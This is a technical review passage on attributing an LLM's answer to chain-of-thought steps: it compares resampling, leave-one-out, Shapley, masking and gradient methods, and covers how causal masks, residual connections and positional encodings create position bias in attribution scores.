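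Strong models often reach the right answer despite an error in their written reasoning. In *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, a study posted on a web forum, Gao (2023) changed one random number in a chain by up to 3, discarded everything after it and had the model continue. Among chains that had originally led to the right answer, GPT-4 still reached it 68% of the time and GPT-3.5 33% of the time, in samples of 100. The wrong number had little total effect in many of GPT-4's chains, although a person following the written calculation would have carried the error through.

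The reverse problem affects steps that follow automatically from earlier ones. After "2 cans of 3 balls make 6", nearly every new attempt at the next step will be "5 + 6 = 11". Resampling then gives that step a score near zero, while leave-one-out may give it the highest score in the chain. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, recommends reporting how often resampling changed the step at all. If it never did, a score of zero is not evidence about the step's influence. Bogdan and colleagues partly avoid the problem by counting only replacements whose meaning differs enough from the original.

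The result also depends on the comparison used. Mahale studied agents, which are models that act through a series of decisions and tool calls, by simulating a four-step chain without a language model. Steps 1, 2 and 3 are coin flips with values 0 or 1. Step 4 copies step 2 with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4, so steps 1 and 3 have no effect on it. In the run below, the outcome was 1.

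| Step | Effect with new randomness | Effect with the original randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (decisive) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (copies step 2) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The first column of effects compares the observed outcome with the average after resampling a step and everything that follows. Step 1 scores as high as step 2 because resampling step 1 also resamples step 2. This artifact favours early steps. Reusing the original random draws for later steps removes it, as in the next column. Bogdan and colleagues also avoid it by comparing new runs that keep a step with new runs that replace it. On Mahale's chain, their comparison would give 0, −0.45, 0 and −0.05.

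*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles the artifact by defining the cause as the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero, meaning the last point at which a new decision could have changed the outcome. This rule favours late steps by design. When Mahale applied it to 60 runs of the simulated chain, it picked step 4 every time, although step 2 had the largest effect with the original randomness in 52 of them. Mahale regards both choices as defensible, since the rule locates the point where the outcome became fixed and the largest effect locates the decision that made the difference.

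A step can be active even when its total effect is exactly zero. In about one run in ten, step 4 reverses step 2. Changing step 2 then moves one half of the outcome up and the other half down by the same amount, so the total effect is zero even though the direct effect has a size of 0.25.

### What each method measures

| Method | Later steps | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | stay as written | direct effect of very small changes |
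| Leave-one-out, including AttriCoT | stay as written | direct effect of removal |
| ContextCite | some are missing in each trial | direct effect, averaged over incomplete chains |
| Attention suppression | stay as written, but can't draw on the step | direct effect of blocking access |
| Truncation | cut off | effect on an answer given early |
| Planted change, then regeneration | written anew | total effect of that change |
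| Resampling | written anew | total effect compared with what the model might otherwise have written |

The table omits attention weights because they describe how the model mixed information in one run, not the effect of changing anything. Methods such as CAGE add up influence along paths through the chain to estimate something like a total effect from direct effects. The sum is exact in a linear system and an approximation elsewhere.

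Gradient scores come from a single pass over fixed text. They include changes that step 1 causes in the model's internal vectors for step 2. But the tokens of step 2 remain "5 + 6 = 11", and the calculation doesn't account for the sampling that could have produced "5 + 5 = 10". "Direct" therefore means that the influence doesn't pass through rewritten text, though it may still pass through the model's internal processing of the original text. A gradient of the total effect has to average over many sampled chains, as policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning do.

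Even two methods that work on fixed text can disagree. Relevance propagation divides the output score among the inputs by passing it backwards through the network, and researchers use it to approximate leave-one-out with less compute. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Splitting the score equally at each multiplication gives the factors 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. Leave-one-out gives every factor 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. The paper's experiments used image classifiers and BERT, an older model for classifying text, so the size of the problem in reasoning chains is unknown.

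Bogdan and colleagues compared a measure of direct effects, attention suppression, with a measure of total effects, resampling, on chains from a 14-billion-parameter model working on hard maths problems. They used both to score the influence of each sentence on each later one. The two sets of scores correlated positively in 19 of 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. This fits the distinction, since nearby sentences have less text between them through which indirect influence can pass. Sampling noise also lowers both correlations, so indirect effects don't explain the whole gap between 0.34 and 1.

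Calling a step "necessary" can leave the same choice unstated. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines a step's necessity by the effect of corrupting it and following it with steps "possibly adapted" to the corruption. In Roger's chain, the first step is necessary if and only if the second step adapts.

### Redundancy and Shapley values

Models often state a result twice, for example as "5 + 6 = 11" and then "So Roger has 11 balls". If either sentence alone is enough for the answer, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, even though deleting both would remove the result.

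The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, deals with this by considering every order in which one could add the steps to an empty chain. A step's score is its average contribution at the moment it joins:

score of step i = average over all orders of [v(steps already present, plus i) − v(steps already present)]

Here v is the quantity of interest, such as the probability of the answer 11. Let v be 1 when at least one of the two sentences is present and 0 when neither is. In one order, the first sentence contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, and in the other order these contributions are swapped. Averaging over the two orders gives each sentence one half.

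Two steps that are both indispensable also get a Shapley value of one half each. Leave-one-out gives each of them a score of 1, which counts the same effect twice. Shah simulated an agent failure that needs two bad steps together and estimated their Shapley values at 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.455. An auditor therefore can't tell from a Shapley value of one half whether the answer would change without the step, so it helps to report the leave-one-out score too.

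Shapley values can divide either kind of effect. Shah fixed some steps and had the agent make all the other decisions again, which gives shares of a total effect. Gao replaced numbers in a finished chain with underscores and measured the probability of each later number, which gives shares of direct effects. Gao chose Shapley values because larger models seemed to draw on several places in the text. If a model uses the majority value among three copies of a number, changing one copy barely affects the result, but each copy should receive a third of the credit.

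Gao reported no averages by position. In the example chain for GPT-4, some numbers were copies of earlier ones, and a 3 depended heavily on the "23 − 20" just before it. The subtraction is enough to explain that dependence without a preference for nearby text. On that one example, the scores were more spread out for GPT-4 than for two older models.

Gao described the analysis as less rigorous than he would have liked. The computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of items, and 20 steps already have more than a million subsets. Sampling can reduce the computation. Underscores are unusual input, and the scores need not match the flow of information inside the model. A reader objected that Shapley values assume items can come in any order, whereas order matters in text. The calculation keeps the text in order and only varies which numbers are visible. The objection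 is stronger for total effects, because a later step may exist only because of an earlier one.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test for redundancy with far fewer trials. They make the model answer immediately after a step and measure how much altering the numbers in that step changes the probability of the original answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also altered. Their True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes. A step that restates an earlier result may score zero in the first test but high in the second, where it holds the only correct copy of that result.

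Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, which suggests that when a needed result appears twice, the two copies don't both get low scores. The study covers models of up to 1.1 trillion parameters, much larger than those in most other work on this question. Even for Kimi-K2.6, the largest, about 35% of steps on a maths benchmark scored 0.005 or less.

Later steps scored higher on average, possibly because the model has low confidence in its eventual answer early in the chain. If the model gives that answer a probability of 2% with an early step intact, altering the step can lower the probability by at most two percentage points. Distance from the answer can't explain the difference, because the method cuts off all later steps when it scores a step, which puts every scored step next to the answer. The cutoff also means that when an early step sets up a later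 calculation, its score leaves out the effect it has on the answer through that calculation.

### Deleting a step and masking it

Leave-one-out can either delete a step's text or mask it, which stops later tokens from attending to the step but leaves every token in its original position. Deleting a 12-token step moves everything after it 12 positions earlier, so the question is 12 tokens closer to the answer. In a model that gives more weight to nearby text, this shift alone may increase the question's influence, and the shift is larger for longer steps.

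Deletion can also change the tokens next to the cut. Wei and colleagues found that newline characters there sometimes merged with their neighbours into different tokens, which made it harder to match the shortened text to the original.

Masking has side effects of its own. Attention weights must add up to 1, so when one step's weights become zero, all the others grow:

new weight = old weight / (1 − weight of the masked step)

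If the masked step held 40% of the attention weight, masking it raises every other token's share by two thirds. Deleting the step has a similar effect. How much a mask blocks also depends on where it applies. If it only stops the answer from attending to step 1, information from step 1 can still reach the answer through the model's vectors for step 2. Bogdan and colleagues prevent this by blocking attention to step 1 from all later tokens in every layer.

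Like deletion, masking gives the model unfamiliar input, because it leaves a stretch of positions that later tokens can't attend to. A fair comparison would apply both to the same steps and score them in the same way, which Wei and colleagues' tests don't do. Their version of Bogdan and colleagues' masking method appears to delete the text as well, so AttriCoT's advantage over that version is little evidence for whether deletion or masking works better.

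Altering a step while keeping the later ones avoids gaps but creates contradictions. In Mahale's simulated chain, changing step 2 leaves a step 4 that the process would have produced only about 10% of the time. If step 4 copies step 2 with probability 0.99, that figure falls to 1%. The more consistently a model follows its own steps, the less likely it would be to produce the altered chain. For example, if a chain contains "2 cans of 3 balls make 5" and then "5 + 6 = 11", a model may answer 11 because it has detected the mistake.

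## Theory of position bias in transformers

A transformer can give some positions more influence than others even before training. The causal mask and the way layers pass information upwards both contribute to this bias. Position encoding also matters, though researchers disagree about which positions the most common encoding favours.

### Three tokens and two layers

Take a text of three tokens and suppose that attention ignores content. Each token then spreads its weight equally over everything the mask allows:

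- token 1 gives weight 1 to itself
- token 2 gives 1/2 each to tokens 1 and 2
- token 3 gives 1/3 each to tokens 1, 2 and 3

After one layer, the last position holds an equal mix of the three tokens. In the second layer it again takes a third from each position, but two of those positions now hold mixtures. Position 1 still holds only token 1, position 2 holds half of it, and position 3 holds a third. The share of token 1 in the final result is therefore:

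1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.61

The same sum gives 0.28 for token 2 and 0.11 for token 3. Multiplying the matrix of attention weights by itself computes all these sums at once. No single layer gives token 1 extra weight, but it ends up with more than five times the weight of token 3 because three routes lead from token 1 to the last position and only one leads from token 3.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this drift continues as layers stack up. With enough layers, the first token's share approaches 1 at every position, and the share of any later token j shrinks at least as fast as

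C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

Here t is the number of layers after the first, C is a constant below 1, and ε is a lower limit on the attention weights. The proof requires bounded model parameters and the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights that are never exactly zero, but it doesn't require uniform attention. Restricting each token's attention to a window of recent text slows the drift but doesn't stop it, since information can still travel from window to window.

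A model may need a very large number of layers to get close to the limit. If ε is 0.0001, the bracket for token 2 is still 0.997 after 30 layers, so the formula guarantees almost nothing at a realistic depth. Trained models often have attention weights much smaller than 0.0001.

### Encodings that favour nearby text

Models also need a positional encoding, which represents each token's position. ALiBi, one of the simplest, lowers each attention score by a constant m times the distance between the two tokens, so attention within a layer falls exponentially with distance.

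Across layers, this decay competes with the growing number of routes from early tokens. Wu and colleagues show that the influence of a token at distance x is proportional, up to constant factors, to

(number of routes from that token) × e^(−mx)

The product peaks about t / (e^m − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.8, the value in their experiments, a model with 30 layers would draw most on text about 24 tokens back. With m = 0.01, the peak would be about 3,000 tokens back. In a reasoning chain of a few hundred tokens, the model would draw most on the last sentence or two with the larger m and on the beginning with the smaller one.

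To check the theory, Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks on sequences of eight labelled items followed by a query. The network had to return the label of the item that matched the query, and in training that item was equally likely to be in any position. In the tests, two positions held identical items, but only one had the right label. Swapping which one was right showed whether the network was biased toward the earlier or the later position.

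Deeper networks were more biased towards earlier positions, whatever the positional encoding. The ALiBi-style penalty shifted the bias back towards recent items more than did rotary encoding, which most large models now use.

### Why real models don't collapse onto the first token

Large pretrained models have dozens of layers, yet the first token doesn't have all the influence on their output. Wu and colleagues left this mismatch with their theorem as an open problem. The theorem omits residual connections, which add each layer's output to the vector that layer received, so each position keeps a copy of what it already held.

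A simple way to include them is to average the two parts, with a share λ for attention and 1 − λ for the old vector. If λ is 1/2 in the three-token example, token 3 keeps 2/3 of itself in each layer and takes 1/6 from each of the others. Two layers then give 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, a U shape with its low point in the middle. More layers change the picture again:

| Calculation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
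|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, 2 layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| λ = 1/2, 2 layers | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| λ = 1/2, 4 layers | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| λ = 1/2, 10 layers | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| λ = 1/10, 10 layers | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

With λ fixed at 1/2, the U shape is gone by the fourth layer and the collapse is well under way by the tenth. Ten layers with λ = 1/10 look much like two layers with λ = 1/2, and in both cases the λ values add up to 1 across the layers.

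*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) accounts for residual connections and lets λ differ from layer to layer. It assumes bounded parameters, as Wu and colleagues do, and bounded positional penalties. Every token keeps some influence on its own position if the sum of the λ values stays finite as the number of layers grows, but all influence collapses onto the first token if the sum grows without limit. The theorem of Wu and colleagues is the special case where every λ equals 1.

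For models of ordinary depth, the theory needs one more assumption, roughly that later tokens' attention is centred no earlier in the text than earlier tokens' attention. Given this assumption, stacking layers under a causal mask tends to move influence towards the beginning, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour recent tokens both tend to move it towards the end.

These tendencies don't guarantee a U shape. The paper includes a three-token counterexample that satisfies the assumptions and gives the middle token about 84% of the influence.

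Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the theory on ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using three collections of text. They estimated λ in each layer by comparing the contributions of attention and the residual connection, then predicted how much each input position would influence the next token. They measured the actual influence with gradients. They scored the distance between the predicted and measured profiles from 0 (identical) to 1 (all the influence at opposite ends). The average distance was 0.62 for predictions without residual connections, 0.60 with λ fixed at 1/2, and 0.09 with the estimated values of λ.

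So they explain the missing collapse by arguing that attention contributes too little, over the layers these models have, to erase the influence of later tokens. They leave open whether the λ values would have a finite sum in an infinitely deep model.

They also multiplied the attention output in every layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six of the models. Weaker attention should move influence towards the end, and stronger attention towards the beginning. The average shift was in the predicted direction in all twelve cases, though four of the 24 measurements were too small to distinguish from zero. The theory overestimated most of the shifts. For Qwen3-8B with attention at 0.8, the last 26 positions gained 2.3 percentage points of influence, compared with a predicted 7.0.

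The close fit is weaker evidence about architecture than it might seem. For models with rotary encodings, the prediction uses the trained model's actual attention on the test texts, so it already includes any learned preference for recent words. For ALiBi models, the researchers set content to zero but still estimated λ from trained networks.

### The U shape before training

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) avoids this circularity by studying untrained models. With random parameters, attention is close to uniform, so the three-token calculation with a fixed λ applies almost directly. Chowdhury derives exact formulas for longer texts and compares them with the gradients of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model on 2,048 tokens. The gradients had the predicted U shape, with or without rotary encoding. Those of a pretrained copy had the same broad shape, but with sharp peaks at document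 boundaries.

The late end of this U is only one token wide. Under uniform attention, each token has less influence than the one before it, except for the last, which benefits from its own residual connection. If we extend the two-layer example with λ = 1/2 to twelve tokens, divided into three steps of four, the steps get 0.33, 0.23 and 0.44, but 0.29 of the last step's 0.44 comes from its final token. Without that token, the last step would have the lowest score.

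This matters for reasoning chains because the last position before the answer often isn't part of a step. In the format Ferrao and colleagues used, the words "The answer is" stood between the chain and the number. The mask and the residual connections can't by themselves produce a steady rise across whole steps. Such a rise also requires attention to favour nearby text, whether because of the positional encoding or what the model learned.

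### Attention rollout

Averaging attention equally with the old vector and multiplying through the layers is also an attribution method, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) named attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. For the three-token text, rollout would give the row 0.32, 0.24, 0.44, even though attention in that example ignores content. An auditor who saw those scores for three reasoning steps could easily conclude that the last step mattered most and the middle one least.

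Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout to improve on raw attention weights, which become hard to interpret in higher layers because each position holds a mixture of information from different tokens. They trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out one token at a time to see how much each one affected the prediction. At the final layer, raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the blanking results, and rollout had 0.71.

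That model had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that a causal mask will bias rollout towards the first tokens, and they recommend correcting for how many positions can attend to each token. The λ = 1/2 predictions fit poorly in the tests by Herasimchyk and colleagues, which suggests that the bias is large in deep models. If plain rollout in such a model gave most of the weight to late tokens, the result would therefore be the opposite of the method's usual bias.

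The error doesn't always go in that direction. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model that takes images as input, found large artifacts at the last two image patches, and suggested that the causal mask might be the cause. A direct check is to repeat the calculation with uniform attention and the same number of layers and tokens. Only the difference between the two results can reflect what the model attended to.

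### Attention sinks

In many trained models, a large share of attention goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this position an attention sink. A common explanation is that softmax makes attention weights add up to 1, so when no token is relevant to a calculation, the model learns to put the spare weight somewhere harmless. In line with this, earlier studies that Wu and colleagues cite found weaker sinks after replacing softmax with a function that can output zero.

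Wu and colleagues connect sinks to their collapse theorem. If every token can attend to the first K tokens, the theory predicts that influence will concentrate on all K, and sinks do appear on all of them, a pattern their small networks reproduced. But a sink is a large weight within one layer, while the theorem concerns the product of many layers. Uniform attention produces the collapse without any sink, so the theorem can't fully explain sinks.

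Raw attention to a sink is a poor measure of importance, partly because attention multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the token, so a token with a large weight can still contribute little. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.01, while a token in step 2 has a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 1. The first token's contribution then has length 0.008 and the other's has length 0.05, although the first token's weight is sixteen times as large.

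Another reason is the causal mask, which prevents the first position from using any later token. The vector at that position is therefore the same for every text that begins with the same token. Many models start every input with a fixed marker, and the marker's vector contains no information about whether Roger has 5 balls or 9, however much attention it gets.

An attention sink can also distort comparisons between steps. If it absorbs 80% of the attention in one layer and 40% in another, the steps in the chain share three times as much weight in the second layer. Averaging raw weights over layers then counts the second layer more heavily, whether or not it contributes more to the answer.

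### Do rotary encodings impose decay?

The model sets an attention weight by comparing a query vector from the token receiving information with a key vector from the token supplying it. The score is their dot product, which for vectors of a given length is highest when they point in the same direction. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) splits both vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the score only through the difference between the query's and key's rotation angles, which depends on the distance between the tokens.

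Different pairs of dimensions rotate at different speeds, typically from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. If the query and key point the same way in a pair before rotation, that pair's contribution to the score at distance d is proportional to cos(speed × d). For the fastest pair, this cosine is −0.99 at 3 tokens and 0.96 at 6, so the contribution oscillates rather than decays. For the slowest pair, the cosine is still 0.98 at 2,000 tokens.

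RoPE's inventors argued that the combined score tends to fall with distance. In *Round and Round We Go!* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues reply that this argument depends on queries and keys being aligned before rotation, for instance because all their entries are equal. If they start out misaligned, rotation can align them as distance grows, which raises the score. For random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key gives the highest attention weight at exactly that distance.

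Barbero and colleagues examined Gemma 7B, a Google model with 7 billion parameters, and found that this flexibility has practical uses. Some parts of the model used the fastest rotations to attend almost entirely to the previous token. Overall, though, the model relied mostly on the slowest rotations, which the researchers suspect carry meaning more than position.

Wu and colleagues derive decay for RoPE, but only for the slowest rotation, with nearly aligned queries and keys, and in texts short enough that the rotation stays within half a turn. Even then, the decay is much gentler than ALiBi's. Because the result depends on these conditions, it is compatible with that of Barbero and colleagues, who deny only that decay has to happen. *LLM Biases* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the general formula, which allows a positional bias without fixing its direction.

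*HoPE* (2024) reports that attention in trained models decays with distance only locally and forms a U shape over the whole text, a pattern it traces to learned components. On this evidence, an auditor can't infer a recency bias from a model's use of RoPE alone.

### From general theory to reasoning chains

Attention in trained models is far from uniform and depends on both the text and the training data. Wu and colleagues' small networks showed the "lost in the middle" pattern, a U shape in which retrieval is worst for items in the middle, only when the training data favoured both ends. Chowdhury found a U shape in the gradients of untrained models, but notes that gradients don't directly measure how accurately a model retrieves information. Later work on trained models has measured positional profiles with content held constant, and task accuracy by position.

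The theory's implications also depend on where the chain sits in the input. The first tokens belong to the prompt, which in the study by Ferrao and colleagues contained eight worked examples, so a bias towards the first tokens would raise the scores of the prompt rather than those of step 1. The steps would lie towards the right-hand side of any U-shaped curve. If the rise there is broad enough, their scores would increase along the chain even if every step mattered equally.

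Nobody has tested this inference in the theoretical work. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence in web pages and encyclopedia articles cut to 256 or 2,048 tokens. Recent words in such texts help predict the next one for grammatical reasons, which may account for some of the influence they found at late positions.

A chain of thought also differs from these texts because the model wrote it. A model with a recency bias may write steps that build mainly on the step just before, so the late steps may actually contain the information needed for the answer. The theory describes how influence spreads through a fixed text, so it cannot represent this effect of the bias on what the model writes.

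## Attribution tests that hold content constant

Two studies measure how attribution scores vary with position when content stays constant. Rahimi and colleagues use their sliding window, while Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, use meaningless sequences of punctuation. Neither study uses reasoning chains, but both show how much of an attribution profile can come from position alone.

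### Integrated gradients and conductance

A plain gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss an input that matters. In an example adapted from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018), the output is 2x, capped at 1. At x = 1, the gradient is zero because a tiny change in x doesn't change the output, although the output would fall to 0 if x were 0.

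Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoid this problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x. For text, the baseline can be a vector of zeros in place of each token's vector. The score of input i is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so x scores 1, which is the whole output. This match between the scores and the change in output is called completeness.

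The scores still depend on the baseline and the path. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the original axioms need an extra assumption to single out the family of methods that includes integrated gradients.

Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, extends the method to hidden layers. It measures how much of the change in the output passes through a given part of a layer. For the vector h at position s of layer ℓ, Rahimi and colleagues compute:

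C_ℓ(s) = Σ_d ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h_{ℓ,s,d}) × (∂h_{ℓ,s,d}/∂α) dα

Here f is the model's raw score for the next token, before conversion to a probability, and d indexes the numbers in the vector. The first factor is how sensitive f is to one of those numbers. The second is how fast that number changes as the input moves from the baseline to the real text. A position therefore gets a high score if its vector changes a lot along the path and those changes affect f.

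### Ten words in every position

Rahimi and colleagues moved their ten-word window along eight texts: two spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific texts. They left out words near the start and end that couldn't reach all ten positions, so every remaining word appeared once in each position. For each layer, they averaged the scores over all the words at each position to get a profile of ten numbers. They repeated this on one of the stories with its words shuffled.

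The models were GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. The first two learn a separate vector for each position, and the other two use rotary encoding.

The profiles from natural and scrambled text correlated above 0.99. In early layers, the last two positions held about 30–40% of the total score, compared with 20% under an even split. This share grew with depth until, in the last layer, nearly all of the score was on the last token. The first two positions held less than 15% in most layers, but over 25% in early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo. Fifty-word windows from the two stories produced similar profiles with a deeper dip in the middle.

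The first version of the paper, from January 2026, concluded that the bias is "intrinsic to model architecture". A later version calls the pattern "model-internal", which is easier to defend because all four models were trained, and a tendency learned from ordinary text could produce the same profiles as a bias built into the design. Repeating the measurement on untrained copies would help separate the two explanations.

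### Why the last layer credits only the last word

The model predicts the next token from the last layer's vector at the last position. Changing that layer's vector at any other position has no effect on f, so the conductance there is zero and the last position gets the whole score for any text. But the vector at the last position contains information that attention brought in from earlier words, so the concentration on the last token doesn't show that the model ignores them.

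A hypothetical model with a three-word input shows how this produces a rising recency share. Each word adds 1 to f. Layer 1 copies the first word's contribution to the last position, and layer 2 does the same for the second word.

| Stage | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After layer 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| After layer 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last position's share of the attribution triples even though all three words matter equally. The same movement of information must cause some of the increase with depth in real models.

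The scores therefore apply to positions within a layer, not to the words originally at those positions. Rahimi and colleagues define the scores this way, but they also say the profiles show how input positions drive predictions. They used Captum, a software library whose layer conductance function returns one total for each hidden neuron. A different Captum function divides a neuron's total among the input tokens.

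Dividing the totals this way and then adding up over all the neurons in a layer would give the same token scores at every layer. This follows from the chain rule:

Σⱼ (∂F/∂yⱼ) × (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) = ∂F/∂xᵢ

The left side adds up the influence of token i through every neuron yⱼ in a layer, and the right side doesn't depend on the layer. Integrating either side along the path gives the token's ordinary integrated gradient. In the three-word model, each word would get a third at every stage. Token scores therefore can't become more concentrated on recent words with depth, so the layer-by-layer rise is not evidence that the model uses early words less and less.

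Measurements at the early layers come closest to reflecting the words themselves, because less mixing has occurred. In these layers, the last two words get 1.5 to 2 times an even share. This modest preference makes sense for a model that predicts ordinary text, where the last few words often determine the grammar of the next word.

The same problem affects a finding about types of words. In most layers, function words such as "the" and "of" had a higher recency share than nouns and verbs, which had a higher primacy share. This difference disappeared in the last layer, and the first version of the paper inferred that word identity matters less in later layers. But if the last position receives all the attribution, each word scores 1 in the window where it comes last and 0 in the other nine, so every word averages 0.1 regardless of how the model used it.

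### What a correlation of averages can show

Each number in a profile is an average over hundreds of words, which removes most of the effect of content. A correlation above 0.99 between such averages doesn't mean that position determines an individual word's score.

Suppose each score is the sum of a position effect with a standard deviation of 1 and a content effect with a standard deviation of 3. Position then explains 1 / (1 + 9) = 10% of the variance in individual scores. If the words are independent, averaging over 900 of them, roughly the length of each story, reduces the standard deviation of the content effect to 3 / √900 = 0.1. The profiles of two such texts will then correlate at about 1 / (1 + 0.01) = 0.99. The share of variance that position explains in individual scores would be more informative than this correlation.

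Correlation also doesn't measure the strength of a bias. A profile that gives 9% to each of the first nine positions and 19% to the last correlates perfectly with one that gives 2% to each of the first nine and 82% to the last. In late layers, a high correlation is almost guaranteed anyway, because every text must produce a spike at the last position.

The scrambling result does support a narrower conclusion, that attribution scores can be higher on average for recent positions even when the word order is meaningless. This pattern can therefore arise without any reasoning. It is unclear how far this applies to whole reasoning steps, because a ten-word window is shorter than many of them. A rise within the window may reflect how scores are distributed inside the last sentence.

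### Punctuation with random labels

Kamp and colleagues trained two classifiers, BERT (110 million parameters) and the newer ModernBERT (149 million), to sort meaningless sequences of 20 tokens into two classes. One dataset contained only periods and commas in random order. The others used either "table", "the" and periods, or a set of different punctuation marks. The labels were random, so the classifiers had nothing to learn and performed at chance.

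They trained each model from ten random seeds and used six attribution methods to find the most important token in each of 1,000 test sequences. An unbiased method should pick each of the 20 positions about 5% of the time. To measure departures from this, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They made three comparisons:

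- the same method on models trained from different seeds, to see whether its preferences are stable
- the method's pooled choices against an even distribution, to measure its overall bias
- the method against the other methods, to see how unusual it is

They made the same comparisons for types of token, since a method may also prefer periods to commas.

On ModernBERT with periods and commas, plain gradients strongly favoured the first token. Integrated gradients, on the same model and sequences, selected positions more evenly but favoured periods over commas. In BERT, the position bias was mostly towards the end. The choice between these two gradient methods could therefore determine whether an auditor finds an early peak or a fairly even profile in the same text, and switching models could move the bias from early to late.

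Kamp and colleagues argue that if the model were the only source of bias, all methods would show the same bias, so some of it must come from the methods. This assumes that the methods measure the same thing. A model could be sensitive to tiny changes in the first token without depending on it much over the whole path from the baseline. Both gradient methods would then be right, even though they disagree.

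They also found that the method least like the others had the largest position bias in all six combinations of model and artificial dataset. This supports treating disagreement between methods as a warning sign, though methods that agree can still share a bias.

Standard checks did not detect the bias in plain gradients. These checks remove either the top-scoring token or all the others and measure how much the classifier's output changes. The output changed little under any attribution method, because the classifiers had not learned anything that removing tokens could disrupt.

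A second experiment used real sentences on subjects such as climate and traffic. Both classifiers were almost perfect at deciding whether a text described a causal relation. Each text had three sentences, all causal or all non-causal, and each set of three appeared in all six orders. The sentence with the strongest signal therefore came first, second and last equally often, so an unbiased attribution method should find its top token in each position a third of the time.

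BERT's scores were still slightly biased towards the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. This suggests that position affects the scores more when the text has no clear signal. If so, tests on meaningless text would overestimate the bias on real reasoning.

ModernBERT doesn't fit that explanation. Its bias was only 0.01–0.03 on non-causal texts, and on causal texts it ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP. For comparison, picking the three places 25%, 30% and 45% of the time would give a distance of about 0.11. LIME fits a linear model to random removals, much as ContextCite does, while Partition SHAP approximates Shapley values.

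BERT and ModernBERT have no causal mask and don't write chains of thought, so the results are better evidence that attribution methods can disagree about position than that reasoning models have a particular bias.

### Relevance assigned to positions

Another approach gives part of the score to the positional encoding itself. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, do this for relevance propagation. Some models add a position vector P to each token's vector E. For each number in these vectors, their rule is essentially:

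relevance of the position = relevance of the sum × P / (P + E)

If the position term P is 1, the token term E is 3 and their sum has a relevance of 8, the method assigns 2 to the position and 6 to the token. Counting only the token would lose a quarter of the relevance. For rotary encodings, the method assigns relevance to the rotations of the queries and keys in each layer.

Bakish and colleagues tested the relevance scores by masking tokens in order of relevance and tracking the model's output. In one such test, where higher results are better, the standard method scored 0.779 on film reviews with LLaMA-2 7B, positional relevance alone scored 0.771, and the two combined scored 0.796. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B, the results were 0.365, 0.374 and 0.377, in the same order.

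Positional relevance varies with the text's content because it depends on how much relevance reaches each token. The method divides one text's scores between tokens and positions, but it doesn't show what another sentence would have scored in the same place. The experiments covered reviews, multiple-choice questions, encyclopedia text and images, but not reasoning chains.

### Building a position-only baseline

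A position-only baseline estimates what another sentence would have scored in the same position. To build one for Roger's chain, we can rotate the three steps so that each appears once in every position, then score each version. All the scores below are invented, and the first row repeats those from the original chain.

| Order of steps | First place | Second place | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|
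| 1, 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

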